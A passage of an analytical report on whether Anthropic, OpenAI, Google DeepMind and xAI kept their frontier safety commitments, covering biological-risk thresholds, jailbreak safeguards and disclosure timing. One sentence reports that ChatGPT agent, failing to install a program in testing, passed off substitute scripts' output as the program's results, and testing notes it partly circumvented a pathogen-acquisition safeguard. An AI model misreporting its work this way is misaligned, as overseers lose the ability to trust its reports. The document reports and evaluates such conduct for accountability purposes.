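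The security standard caused more controversy, because Anthropic changed it eight days before the release. It amended a footnote about insiders, people who could misuse their position in the company to steal a model. In version 2.1, from March, Anthropic promised controls against "most insider risk" and excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". In version 2.2, it promised controls only against "basic" insiders, whom it defined as people without access to systems that process model weights. Anyone who had continuing access or could request temporary access now counted as a "sophisticated" insider, regardless of skill, and was outside the standard.

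Anthropic called this "a minor revision" on its policy page. It argued in the changelog that the biological danger came mainly from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which was more likely to result from a universal jailbreak than from theft of the weights. It also said that relatively few employees were in a position to steal them.

Greenblatt objected the day after the release. Anthropic had not said how many employees could get the relevant access or what counted as a system that processes weights, and he suspected that the group might include a large share of the technical staff. He also thought the change weakened protection against outsiders. The standard still covered organised criminals, who often break in by taking over an employee's account. He doubted that a company that did not have to withstand a dishonest employee could withstand a criminal using that employee's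 login. The rule requiring a second person's approval partly addresses this, because one hijacked account would not be enough. But under the footnote, Anthropic no longer had to stop an insider who found a way around the rule.

Greenblatt was more troubled by the timing. The old policy required full ASL-3 security, or equally strong temporary measures, as soon as Anthropic concluded that it could not rule out that the model had reached the threshold. If Anthropic reached that conclusion before 14 May, while its security met only the new standard, it broke its policy for a time. Greenblatt did not claim to know that this had happened. Anthropic might have used temporary measures that were too burdensome to keep up. It might also have made the formal decision after the amendment, though that would have left barely a week before release. Anthropic did not publish the date of the decision, so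 outsiders cannot tell which is true.

He didn't consider a temporary lapse in Opus 4's security a big deal, and he thought most other companies had worse policies. He also had some sympathy for the view that theft matters less for biological misuse, but pointed out that thieves might take a valuable model for other reasons and that it could then spread widely. Anthropic's argument depends on a theft giving the model to only one group, so it fails if the thief publishes the weights.

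The footnote came up again later that year, in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*. Anthropic's standard covers corporate espionage teams, and the critique argued that the weights were probably not safe from such a team at one of the companies that host Anthropic's models. An Anthropic employee replied that the May amendment had put this threat out of scope. The critic answered that "insiders" could not sensibly include the staff of Google, Amazon or Microsoft. If the employee's reading is right, the amendment excluded far more people than the reference to a "relatively small number of employees" suggested, and it is hard to call the change minor.

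On the public evidence, Anthropic complied with the deployment half of version 2.2 under a reasonable though lenient interpretation. The evidence that it complied with the security half comes almost entirely from Anthropic itself. It reported that 5.2% of its employees worked in security or "security-adjacent" roles, just inside the 5–10% it had expected the standard to require. It also held several outside certifications, but these test general security practices and do not show whether the company could stop the particular thieves specified in its standard.

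### The letter of the 2023 policy

The other accusation concerned an older promise, made in the first version of Anthropic's policy in September 2023, to "define ASL-4 evaluations before we first train ASL-3 models". Anthropic could not yet say what the higher levels should contain, so it promised to define each level before it reached the one below. The definition was to include the dangerous capabilities and tests that would give early warning of them.

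On release day, the journalist Garrison Lovely argued in Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* that the company had launched an ASL-3 model without keeping this promise. An Anthropic spokesperson told him that the 2023 policy was "outdated" and that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. After publication, the company added that its current policy defined capability thresholds for ASL-4. Lovely replied that the original promise had also covered the warning tests, which the current policy did not include.

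Both sides were partly right. On 31 March 2025, Anthropic had added a threshold called CBRN-4, which a model would reach if it could substantially help a moderately resourced state weapons programme. Anthropic defined substantial help as bringing a team with the skills of newly qualified PhD biologists close to the level of a world-class, state-backed weapons team. Before releasing Opus 4, it tested the model for this threshold with unusual biological engineering problems, short computational tasks and questioning by experts, and concluded that the model was still far from CBRN-4. But in the system card, Anthropic described the work on the ASL-4 threat as "still preliminary" and acknowledged that it was unclear how scores on the engineering questions related to the danger. Anthropic had also not yet specified what protections ASL-4 would require.

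So Anthropic had defined the capability and had some tests, though they were less developed than the 2023 policy had led readers to expect. It is unclear whether Anthropic had both in time, because it had promised to finish before training the model, not just before releasing it. Anthropic used public data from as late as March 2025 to train Opus 4, and it published the CBRN-4 threshold on March 31, 2025.

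A reader of *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* suggested on a discussion forum that Anthropic may not yet have had to keep its promise, because it had only treated Opus 4 as if the model had reached the ASL-3 threshold. The 2023 wording makes this hard to accept. It required the definition before training continued "beyond when ASL-3 evaluations are triggered", and Anthropic had designed those evaluations to give a warning before a model became dangerous. The 2023 tests were not the same as the 2025 ones, but Opus 4 exceeded the rule-in line on one of the two virology tasks.

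Anthropic's better defence is that it had withdrawn the promise. It wrote in the March changelog that it had "decided not to maintain" the commitment because defining levels in sequence added "unnecessary complexity". It promised instead to review all its thresholds whenever it moved to a new set of protections. The 2023 policy allowed amendments if the board approved them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and the changelog was public. But on its policy page, Anthropic summarised the March revision as "minor updates" and mentioned the new promise without saying that it replaced an old one. Anthropic did not break the policy in force in May 2025, but it had dropped a promise less than two months before the release that would have tested it, which counts as erosion by the definition used here.

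### The purpose of the promises

Both versions were mainly meant to keep Anthropic from releasing a model that could help cause a catastrophe unless it had adequate protections. By that measure, the company did well. It accepted the burden of ASL-3 on uncertain evidence, even though the model's trial result was within the range Anthropic considered acceptable, and this gave third parties considerably more protection than ASL-2 would have.

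Anthropic also did not use the competitor clause in its 2025 policy, under which it might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent protections and that developer's actions posed a serious risk to the world. Greenblatt thought OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro were about as likely as Opus 4 to have crossed the biological threshold, and that both had much weaker protections. Anthropic could have tried to argue that its own restraint achieved little. In 2023 it had rejected a similar argument, writing that, to avoid a "race to the bottom", it would not accept a danger in its own models because other companies' models posed the same danger.

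The promises were also meant to settle the requirements before a model was finished, because a company with a model ready for release has the most to gain from a lenient standard. Anthropic did less well on this. It decided what "robust" meant while assessing its own safeguards, narrowed the insider rule eight days before launch, and dropped the ASL-4 promise seven weeks before launch. Each decision has a plausible justification, and none made Opus 4 obviously unsafe. But a commitment that the company can revise at the last moment gives third parties little assurance about the next model, when the protections may cost more.

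The insider amendment is also the part of this episode that best fits the prediction that developers will give up burdensome and hidden protections first. Guarding the weights against Anthropic's own engineers slows their work and is invisible to outsiders, while Anthropic kept the more visible classifiers. Anthropic justified the amendment by its view of the biological threat and did not mention the burden or competition, so the timing is the main reason to suspect that either played a part.

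## Did OpenAI keep its commitment with its agent products?

On 17 July 2025, eight weeks after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can browse the web, run code and carry out long tasks for its user. It was the first product OpenAI treated as having High capability in biology. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes this as a precaution, because OpenAI had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

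OpenAI had little competitive reason to be cautious. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI warns that its new ChatGPT Agent has the ability to aid...*, reported that companies were racing to build agents and that Google and Anthropic had already released similar products. Transformer's *OpenAI hits the biorisk alarm with Agent* pointed out that xAI had released Grok 4 without any safety information a week before ChatGPT Agent came out. OpenAI had its own competitor clause but did not announce that it had used it.

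The harder questions concern OpenAI's earlier models, which had similar scores but a lower rating, and its security, about which it published very little.

### Five months "on the cusp"

OpenAI released its first agent, Operator, in January 2025 as a research preview. Operator ran on a model based on GPT-4o and used a web browser by looking at the screen, clicking and typing. OpenAI did not rate it High.

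Deep research, which searches the web and writes long reports with citations, followed on 2 February for subscribers to the expensive Pro plan. It ran on an early version of o3. OpenAI reported that it had finished its safety tests and internal reviews before the launch, and had then tested further before offering the tool to more people. But it did not publish the *Deep Research System Card* (2025) until 25 February, so paying customers had been using the model for 23 days before outsiders could read the evidence that it was safe.

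OpenAI rated deep research "medium" for CBRN risk, which allowed its release under the framework then in force. It had found that the model could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat. In the system card, OpenAI also warned that its models were "on the cusp" of being able to meaningfully help novices create such threats, and said it expected them to reach the High threshold soon.

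OpenAI released o3 on 16 April, the day after it adopted version 2 of its framework. In the system card, OpenAI (2025) repeated the warning almost word for word and again rated the model below High, so it did not have to write a Safeguards Report, its internal assessment of whether a model's protections are sufficient. It did add a monitor that could block dangerous answers about biology. OpenAI ran the monitor on 309 unsafe conversations that testers had produced in about a thousand hours, and the monitor missed four. But the test replayed old conversations, so it did not show what would happen if an attacker changed tactics after being blocked.

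On 23 May, OpenAI switched Operator to o3 and gave it the same rating as o3 (OpenAI, 2025). The company had checked that the new Operator did worse than o3 on its biological tests, but it did not publish the scores.

OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025), published on 18 June, warned that upcoming models would reach High. Fortune (2025) reported that Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, expected this of "some of the successors" of o3. OpenAI promised not to release such a model until it was confident that it had sufficiently reduced the risks, even if it had to delay the launch or switch off features. It had already put early versions of its planned safeguards on o3 and other models, and was using the experience to improve them. OpenAI released ChatGPT agent 29 days after publishing the warning.

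### What ChatGPT agent could do

The best evidence for the High rating came from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that tested a version of the agent without refusal training. SecureBio chose ten questions from World-Class Biology, its test of knowledge that only a few scientists have. The agent answered four correctly, while o3 had averaged 1.5 over ten attempts.

This evidence is limited because SecureBio deliberately picked questions that required a thorough literature search and that o3 usually got wrong. On the whole test, o3 scored 44%. There were also only ten questions, and an agent with o3's 15% chance on each would get four or more right about one time in twenty. The result suggests that the agent was better at finding and combining obscure publications, which is what OpenAI built it to do, but it doesn't show a general advance in biology.

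The other tests mostly showed little change:

| Test | ChatGPT agent | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| World-Class Biology, 10 selected questions | 4 correct | o3 averaged 1.5 |
| Virology Capabilities Test, 15 hard and 10 easier questions | Failed the hard ones, answered the easier ones | Similar to o3 |
| Human pathogens and molecular biology, 10 questions each | Below o3 | The agent had stopped doing long searches during the test |
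| Virology troubleshooting with images, 350 questions | No better than earlier models | Even GPT-4o beat the human average of 40% |
| Finding errors in published laboratory protocols, 108 questions | Best of the models compared | Below the median expert's 42% |
| Hands-on laboratory knowledge | Between 63% and 80% | 63% is the 80th percentile of PhD experts; 80% is the experts' consensus score |

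SecureBio also gave the agent practical computer tasks. The agent designed DNA fragments almost perfectly. It partly succeeded at a task that involved getting around a safeguard on obtaining pathogens, and avoided an error that had usually stopped earlier models. When it failed to install a protein-design program, it wrote substitute scripts and passed off their output as the program's results. Two virologists questioned the agent for about ten hours and found that it could provide background, experimental design and practical advice in response to a single request, while earlier models had needed more steps.

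OpenAI separately asked seven biosafety and biosecurity experts to spend three to five hours each with an unprotected version of the agent. They rated its success on the tasks they tried at about 7.7 out of 10. They thought it would most help graduate students and researchers from neighbouring fields, and might reduce days of research to minutes. People without laboratory experience would still need practical skills and judgement, and some of the agent's mistakes could set even a semi-experienced person back months of work and thousands of dollars. The experts worried most about a resourceful novice who kept going despite such setbacks.

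None of this directly measured novice uplift. Anthropic had at least compared the plans that people wrote with and without an unprotected model, but OpenAI published no such trial for the agent. OpenAI argued that its models had already been close to the threshold, so a series of small gains could have carried them across it even though each new model looked only slightly better than the last. That reasoning is sound, since comparing each model only with its predecessor can miss cumulative gains, but it also means that an earlier model may already have crossed the threshold.

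### How the protections worked

OpenAI expected an attacker to keep questioning the model for weeks or months, so, like Anthropic, it concentrated on preventing universal jailbreaks. It sorted biological content into three categories: weapons-related help with almost no legitimate use, detailed help that could serve either medicine or weapons, and general scientific explanation. It then applied its protections in layers.

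1. **Refusal training.** OpenAI trained the agent to refuse all help with weapons and to withhold detailed, actionable instructions on dual-use biology. On difficult prompts written by testers with relevant PhDs, the agent responded safely 88% of the time, compared with 78% for the earlier o4-mini. On a sample resembling risky real traffic, it did so 97% of the time.
2. **A topic filter.** A fast classifier checked whether the content concerned biology. It caught 96% of biological content, which is its recall. Its precision was 74%, so about a quarter of what it flagged was not about biology. These false alarms did little harm, because the filter only passed content on for closer inspection.
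3. **A reasoning monitor.** A slower model then decided which category the content belonged to and whether the user could see it. On a deliberately hard set of examples, it caught 84% of the dangerous ones, with a precision of 65%. The two filters ran on all of the agent's traffic and checked users' messages, the agent's use of outside tools and its final answers.
4. **Account bans.** Automated systems and human reviewers looked for users trying to make biological weapons. OpenAI could ban them, try to stop them from returning under new accounts and, in extreme cases, tell the police. When it sent two days of its testers' traffic through this process, its staff found and banned every active tester.
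5. **Repairs.** A response team collected reports of jailbreaks from social media, real traffic and a bug bounty for selected researchers, then fixed the filters or retrained the model.

OpenAI was also building a trusted access programme to give vetted customers in biodefence and the life sciences detailed answers on dual-use topics while still blocking help with weapons. The programme was not ready at launch, so legitimate researchers initially faced the same restrictions as everyone else.

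Suppose a dangerous request gets past the refusal training 12% of the time and past the two filters 20% of the time. If these failures were unrelated, about 2.4% of such requests would succeed, and someone who needed dozens of answers would risk a ban long before getting them. But a universal jailbreak makes the failures related, because whatever defeats the protections once will probably defeat them again. The 2.4% estimate is therefore reasonable for casual misuse but unreliable for a skilled attack. Outside testers found universal jailbreaks that worked on early versions, and OpenAI fixed the weaknesses before launch.

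The monitor's 84% isn't comparable to the 98.7% that OpenAI reported for o3's monitor in April, because the July examples included jailbreaks that had fooled an earlier version of the monitor, as well as borderline cases.

OpenAI knowingly tuned its agent's biological filters to catch more dangerous content even though this meant blocking some harmless answers, and its testers reported 25 cases in which the agent seemed too restrictive. This mostly affected biologists. Customers who wanted the agent to book a holiday or fill in a spreadsheet would hardly ever have noticed the filters, so OpenAI gave up fairly little by keeping them.

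### Did the agent's protections meet OpenAI's standard?

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed a confidential Safeguards Report and concluded that the protections reduced the risk enough to meet the framework's condition for deploying a High model. OpenAI published a long summary, including the tests above, so it followed its procedure and gave outsiders a reasonable amount of information to judge.

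It also tested whether the protected agent helped people without a background in biology. They took one-hour quizzes on producing either abrin, a plant toxin, or anthrax. Each person took one quiz with ordinary resources such as search engines and another with the agent as well. On abrin, the average score was 44.7% without the agent and 50.5% with it. On anthrax, the average was 37.8% without the agent and 36.9% with it.

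OpenAI designed the study to detect a large effect, and the results are fairly good evidence against one. But the abrin scores are too uncertain to rule out a smaller gain of up to about 15 percentage points, and an hour-long quiz cannot show what a determined person would learn in three months.

*ChatGPT Agent*, an assessment by AI Lab Watch, a project that follows AI companies' safety practices, judged the agent's misuse protections "moderately robust". Its author thought the weakest assumption was that users would not be able to keep jailbreaking the agent, and doubted that bans would help much because people could open several accounts. The assessment still rated OpenAI's work about equal to Google DeepMind's and Anthropic's and above every other AI company's, though it considered Anthropic better in other ways.

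Security was much harder to assess. OpenAI required practices such as strict limits on who could access a High model, round-the-clock monitoring and regular outside audits. The agent's system card had one short passage on protecting the weights, which listed access controls, hardened infrastructure, limits on outgoing data and monitoring. Its wording was nearly identical to the June announcement, which OpenAI wrote before it treated any model as High.

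OpenAI wrote that it had activated the "associated safeguards" for High capability, but did not make clear whether this included the High security standard. AI Lab Watch called the passage "vacuous". It supposed that OpenAI believed it met the standard, but considered the standard too vague for anyone outside the company to show otherwise. The framework required security controls while a High model was still in development, but OpenAI also did not disclose when it had decided to treat the agent as High or what controls it had before then.

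AI Lab Watch also noted that OpenAI had written nothing about misalignment, the danger that a model might cause harm on its own. OpenAI's framework listed a separate report on misalignment safeguards as a potential response whenever a model reached High in any category, but did not firmly promise one. Such a report would have little to do with a terrorist asking for help, but an agent that acts for its user was an obvious product to publish one for.

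On this evidence, OpenAI kept its commitment on deployment safeguards for ChatGPT agent. It may also have kept its security commitment, but it gave the public almost no way to check. The public had to trust Anthropic's account of its own security too, but Anthropic described particular controls and how they would slow a thief.

### GPT-5 and the later agents

OpenAI released GPT-5 three weeks after the agent, on 7 August. It treated gpt-5-thinking, the reasoning model in the GPT-5 family, as High, again without definitive evidence that the model had crossed the threshold. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) lists the models the two filters covered: gpt-5-thinking, its more powerful "pro" setting and the smaller gpt-5-thinking-mini. It does not list gpt-5-main, the fast model that answered most questions, or gpt-5-thinking-nano, a very small model for software developers. OpenAI presented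 gpt-5-main as the successor to GPT-4o, not to o3, so leaving it out was consistent with putting the strongest protections on the models that reasoned best.

OpenAI also changed how it trained models to refuse requests. Earlier models had mostly learned to either answer a request in full or refuse it entirely, which works badly when a question could come from either a student or an attacker. OpenAI trained GPT-5 to give a safe, general answer and leave out the dangerous detail.

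OpenAI continued to treat its later agents as High capability. For example, when it released the coding agent GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November, it applied the same biological safeguards it had used for GPT-5. A would-be terrorist is unlikely to turn to a coding agent for advice, so OpenAI was basing its safeguards on the underlying model's ability rather than the product's purpose.

### Did o3 need the same protections?

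OpenAI's decision to treat gpt-5-thinking as High makes o3's lower rating harder to defend, because SecureBio found the two models broadly similar. The agent had new research abilities that could help explain why it was rated higher than o3.

| SecureBio test | gpt-5-thinking | o3 | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology | 41.4% | 42.0% | 22.6% |
| Human pathogens | 53.7% | 58.3% | 30.8% |
| Molecular biology | 48.0% | 49.2% | 32.4% |
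| World-Class Biology | 47.6% | 44.1% | Not reported |

The versions without refusal training were also close. On a long virology design task, SecureBio scored GPT-5 at 0.825 and o3 at 0.830. GPT-5 did better at designing DNA that would evade screening, and o3 did better at laboratory automation. On OpenAI's own test of hands-on laboratory knowledge, o3 was still the best model in August.

Boaz Barak, who works on safety at OpenAI, wrote that releasing ChatGPT agent without comprehensive protections would have been "deeply irresponsible", as Nolan reported. This raises the question of why the same wasn't true of o3. AI Lab Watch raised it too, citing the virology test on which o3 had beaten most experts, and criticized OpenAI for never explaining why it thought o3 did not give meaningful uplift.

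OpenAI can reasonably argue that it followed the wording of its rules. Version 2 required the High safeguards for models that had reached the threshold, and let the advisory group decide by "holistic judgment" whether a model had. For a model that only seemed likely to cross it, OpenAI promised to start working on safeguards, which it did. OpenAI could therefore have had real doubts about o3, rated it below High, and still complied with its policy. Anthropic's precautionary rule instead put the burden of proof on showing that a model was below the threshold.

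It is harder to argue that OpenAI followed its disclosure rules for o3. In the same framework, it promised to publish its "reasoning for the deployment decision". For o3 it published test scores, the conclusion that the model was on the cusp, and the rating. It did not explain what result would have changed the rating, although its procedure called for setting such levels in advance. OpenAI particularly needed to explain o3's score on the laboratory protocol test. In April, it reported that o3 with web browsing and without refusals had scored 43%, just above the median expert. It later lowered the figure after removing more cases in which the model might have found the answers online. So, on the figures available when OpenAI rated o3 below High, o3 had passed the median expert's score, which the agent did not reach in July.

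The other defence is that o3 already had some of the protections, including the reasoning monitor and restrictions on dangerous answers, so the practical gap between o3 and the agent was smaller than the gap between their ratings. But OpenAI had not put o3's safeguards through the formal sufficiency review, and it says it significantly improved the technology and the human review process after trying them out on models such as o3. For the three months between the two launches, users had access to a model with biological ability similar to the agent's but less developed safeguards.

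Between April and July, OpenAI mainly changed how much doubt it was willing to accept. o3 did not need the full High safeguards at launch under the standard OpenAI applied in April, but it would have needed them under the standard applied to GPT-5. The July decision was cautious but late. One possible explanation is that the safeguards weren't ready in April, and that OpenAI was more willing to call a model High once doing so would no longer delay a release, though there is no direct evidence for this. However, once OpenAI had built the filters for the agent, extending them to GPT-5 took little extra work, so GPT-5's rating may be weaker evidence of the company's tolerance for delay than the April decision is.

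### Shorter tests and a missing system card

The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025, days before o3's release, that OpenAI had cut safety testing from months to days. Some testers had less than a week with o3, while GPT-4's testers had six months. One GPT-4 tester recalled that some dangerous abilities were discovered only after two months. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made its work more efficient and that it tested its models thoroughly for catastrophic risks. Heidecke thought the company had a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

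The published record supports parts of both accounts. METR evaluated o3 over 15 days, which is longer than the shortest periods in the newspaper's report but much shorter than several months. The evaluation covered the model's ability to act independently, not biology. OpenAI also acknowledged in its new framework that more frequent releases needed tests that could keep up, and "periodic deeper dives" to check those tests. Automating a test can save time without lowering its quality, especially when the test consists of asking a model hundreds of questions.

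For o3, however, the company may have needed the slower kind of testing. The biological results in o3's system card came from four sets of questions. For the agent, OpenAI added SecureBio's assessment, the sessions with seven specialists, and experts who probed for new weapon designs. These additions produced most of the evidence that the agent had become more dangerous. The US and UK government institutes examined o3's biological abilities before release, but OpenAI did not publish what they found. Longer testing might not have changed o3's rating, but it would have made the rating easier to believe, because a company most needs precise evidence when a model is close to a threshold.

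OpenAI also drew criticism for releasing GPT-4.1 to software developers on 14 April without a system card, although it had published cards for GPT-4o and GPT-4.5. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model and would not get one. When OpenAI added the model to ChatGPT in May, Heidecke argued that it introduced no new ways for users to interact with it and was not more intelligent than o3.

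That is a good answer as far as biological risk is concerned. If o3 was below High, a less capable model almost certainly was too, and version 2 of the framework, adopted the day after GPT-4.1's release, promised published results only for "major deployments". But OpenAI decided what counted as major or frontier, and readers had no test results to check its decision against. By not publishing a card, OpenAI disclosed slightly less than it had in the past. This saved the company some work, and most of GPT-4.1's customers would not have noticed the omission.

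## Did Google DeepMind, xAI, Meta and open-weight developers do the same?

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a model card, while advertising that the model beat its rivals by "meaningful margins". It therefore could not argue, as OpenAI could about GPT-4.1, that this was not a frontier model. Google was more careful four months later, when it added biological safeguards to a model that it wasn't sure needed them. xAI launched a model with strong biological knowledge and published the model's safety results six weeks later. Developers that released their models' weights, including Meta, DeepSeek and sometimes OpenAI, could not enforce most of the safeguards described so far.

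### Google's late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

Fortune (2025) reported the missing model card in early April. Google had promised the White House in July 2023 that it would publish reports on its major new models, and it had signed the Seoul pledge in 2024. Tulsee Doshi, the head of product for Gemini, said that Google had already run its safety tests but considered the release "experimental", a limited trial before the full launch. But according to TIME, Google had opened the model to all of its hundreds of millions of free users a few days earlier.

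Google published a short model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro 22 days after the model's release. Kevin Bankston, an adviser at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a think tank, called the card "meager" and saw in it a "race to the bottom on AI safety and transparency". He noted that it lacked results from attempts to trick the model into giving dangerous answers, such as instructions for biological weapons. He thought Google either hadn't finished its tests or was holding back the results until the full launch. *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025) also quotes a Google spokesperson, who called any suggestion that the company had gone back on its commitments "inaccurate". On 28 April, 34 days after the public began using the model, Google expanded the card to 17 pages with details of particular evaluations.

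On 29 August, 60 British parliamentarians repeated the complaint in an open letter organised by the campaign group PauseAI. They accused Google of "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public" (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*). They asked Google to count a model as deployed once the public can use it, to publish safety reports on a fixed timetable, and to name the outsiders who test each model. Google answered that it was fulfilling its public commitments, including the Seoul pledge, and that the UK's AI Security Institute had tested Gemini 2.5. However, it told TIME that it had given the institute the model only after releasing it.

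The letter's case on timing is weaker than it sounds, because the Seoul text asked companies to report their models' capabilities and risks publicly but set no deadline. Its complaint about outside testers is stronger. Companies that signed the Seoul text had promised to explain how outsiders took part in assessing risks. For months Google disclosed only that it had used "third-party external testers", without saying that the British government's testers had started after the public began using the model.

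Google delayed a disclosure that it had promised and that its full launches normally included, which eroded its reporting rather than a safeguard. The delay also doesn't fit well with the prediction that developers weaken hidden protections first, because anyone could see that the model card was missing, and journalists noticed within days. Google evidently thought it could tolerate the bad press.

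### Deep Think reaches the alert threshold

Google handled its next major release differently, publishing a detailed safety report on the day it launched Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, 1 August 2025. The model works on several lines of reasoning in parallel before it answers. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) reports that the model had reached the alert threshold in CBRN tests. Google could not rule out that it had also reached the critical capability level, Google's name for the CBRN threshold itself.

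Google based this mainly on the judgement of 15 experts, eight of its own and seven from outside. They worked through scenarios that covered everything an attacker with few resources would need to do, then estimated how much the model would raise the attacker's chance of success and how much time it would save. They disagreed about how likely an attack was to succeed without the model, but thought the model was substantially more helpful than web searches for some steps. Deep Think also beat Google's earlier models on every biology and chemistry benchmark in the report. Some of its answers to open-ended questions were precise and potentially usable, but it did not consistently get an attacker past all the main obstacles.

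Google published neither the experts' estimates nor the scenarios, which it withheld to prevent misuse. Its evidence is therefore harder to judge than Anthropic's trial, in which outsiders could at least compare the scores with the limits. The outside testers had delivered only interim results by launch day. Google had run its evaluations on a preliminary version of Deep Think that differed slightly from the product.

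Even so, Google acted as though the model might be dangerous. It had not found that Deep Think had reached the critical level, but it wrote the safety case (a structured argument that the protections are sufficient) anyway and had its Responsibility and Safety Council review it before launch. That is precautionary activation, as at Anthropic and OpenAI. The protections followed a similar plan:

- Google identified the difficult steps that an attacker could not avoid, and trained and filtered the model to withhold help with them.
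- It limited how many requests a user could make, which slows down anyone trying to extract a long series of answers.
- An automated system reviewed conversations afterwards and passed suspicious ones to human reviewers, including CBRN specialists, who could have accounts disabled.
- Testers kept looking for jailbreaks, including universal ones.

It is unclear how well any of this worked. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, a comparison of four developers, praised Anthropic and OpenAI for publishing reasonable plans and decent evidence that their safeguards were robust. It found almost nothing comparable from Google, which had not even said that it used classifiers to block dangerous answers. OpenAI had published the share of dangerous content its filters caught, and Anthropic had put a price on universal jailbreaks, but Google gave no figure for either.

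Google reported that it already met RAND SL 2, the security standard its framework recommended, so it had no extra work to do. Anthropic had promised stronger security than Google and had needed many new controls to meet its ASL-3 standard.

Google did accept some loss of usefulness to its customers. Deep Think refused harmless requests more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro and scored 9.9% lower on following instructions while staying safe. Google did not attribute these changes to the biological safeguards, so they are only weak evidence of how those safeguards affected customers.

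### Gemini 3 Pro and the new definition

In November 2025 Google released Gemini 3 Pro and reported that it had reached neither the CBRN alert threshold nor the higher critical level. Google also said that later analysis had found that Deep Think had not reached the critical level. This seems odd at first, because Gemini 3 Pro was the newer model and did significantly better than Deep Think on practical biology questions, with a notable gain in planning DNA cloning. Its performance on virology troubleshooting did not change significantly.

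In September, Google adopted version 3 of its framework, which redefined the CBRN level. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) defines the level as uplift to "low to medium resourced actors" that results in "additional expected harm at severe scale". Under the old definition, a model reached the level if it substantially increased someone's ability to cause a mass casualty event. The new definition is broader because it covers somewhat better-equipped attackers, but it also requires Google to estimate how much harm would follow, which gives the company more room to conclude that a model's impressive answers don't matter much. Google described the change as better calibrated to real-world harm.

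Some evidence supports the lower rating. In scenarios where experts tried to get more from the model than from the web, they found that in biology it mostly saved them time. Outside testers thought Gemini 3 Pro could save time for trained users but offered little to less trained ones, and sometimes made them worse off. Google also considered preliminary results from a laboratory trial with novices, although the trial had used the older Gemini 2.5 Pro. But Google did not publish the analysis that cleared Deep Think or report how Gemini 3 Pro would have rated under the old definition. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much of the change in rating came from better evidence and how much from the new definition.

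Third parties lost little in practice, because Google kept its CBRN protections for Gemini 3 Pro as a precaution, even though it could have used the new rating as an excuse to remove them.

In February 2026 there was a dispute over whether Google had tested a model at all. On 12 February, Google released an updated Deep Think that scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework called for a new risk assessment when an update brought "a material increase in performance". The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies' safety policies, asked whether Google had published one. A spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied, and later added that Google had run further evaluations, which confirmed that it could launch the model safely. Google brought out Gemini 3.1 Pro the following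 week and published a separate model card for it. Gallagher inferred in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that the updated Deep Think had been running on Gemini 3.1 Pro all along.

That inference is plausible, but Google has not confirmed it. A large gain on abstract puzzles also doesn't imply a gain in biology. But in August 2025 Google ran full evaluations on the first Deep Think because it differed so much from Gemini 2.5 Pro, and published them on launch day. By that standard, a model that more than doubled its predecessor's score should also have had full evaluations published at launch. If Google did run the additional tests, it kept its promise to assess the model and fell short only on disclosure.

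In July 2026 Google still said that no model had reached a critical level. Helen King, the company's vice president of responsibility, told Axios that Google would not launch a model that was reaching one unless it had appropriate protections (*Google bets that AI can stop bioweapons*). Her statement did not cover models that reached only the lower "tracked" level for CBRN, which Google had added in April. That level applies to "significant" rather than "severe" harm and calls for its own assessment and protections. The research organisation GovAI welcomed the addition in *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* (2026), but found that Google had not explained where significant harm ends and severe harm begins.

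### xAI launches first and reports later

xAI met the Seoul pledge's deadline for a safety framework only with a draft. xAI (2025) published it on 10 February and expected it to apply only to future models "not currently in development". It promised an update within three months. The Midas Project (2025) listed xAI, along with Meta and Mistral, among the companies that had not lived up to every part of the pledge.

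The three months ended on 10 May without a new framework. On 9 July, xAI released Grok 4 without a safety report, presenting it as one of the strongest models in the world. If xAI had begun developing Grok 4 by February, the draft did not apply to it, and xAI launched its most capable model under no safety framework, fourteen months after pledging to have one.

Researchers at rival companies publicly objected to xAI's release of Grok 4 without a safety report. Samuel Marks of Anthropic called the release "reckless" and asked which tests xAI had run and whether the results called for more safeguards. Boaz Barak of OpenAI made a similar complaint and noted that even DeepSeek published this kind of information, according to Futurism's *Ring The Alarm*. Both researchers' employers had recently been criticized for their own disclosures, but the charge that xAI had published no safety report was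 easy to check, and xAI did not dispute it. Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI and directs the Center for AI Safety, replied only that the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities. *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports* (Nolan, 2025) points out that he did not give the results.

Biological filters arrived soon after the launch. The author of *xAI’s Grok 4 has no meaningful safety guardrails* (2025) had tested the model on 10 and 11 July, and noted on 15 July that xAI had added simple keyword filters for some chemical and biological queries. xAI released its safety results on 20 August, six weeks after the launch. They showed why the delay mattered. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) describes the model's "expert-level biology capabilities" as the area of highest concern:

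| Test, without safeguards | Grok 4 for developers | Grok 4 on the web | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting, text questions only | 60% | 71% | 22.1% |
| Finding errors in laboratory protocols | 47% | 44% | 38.4% |
| Multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology | 87% | 88% | Not reported |

xAI left out the virology questions that rely on images, so the comparison with experts is rough. The gap is still very large. If xAI had these results before the launch, as Hendrycks's reply suggests it might have, it released the model knowing that it outperformed virologists and tightened the protections only afterwards.

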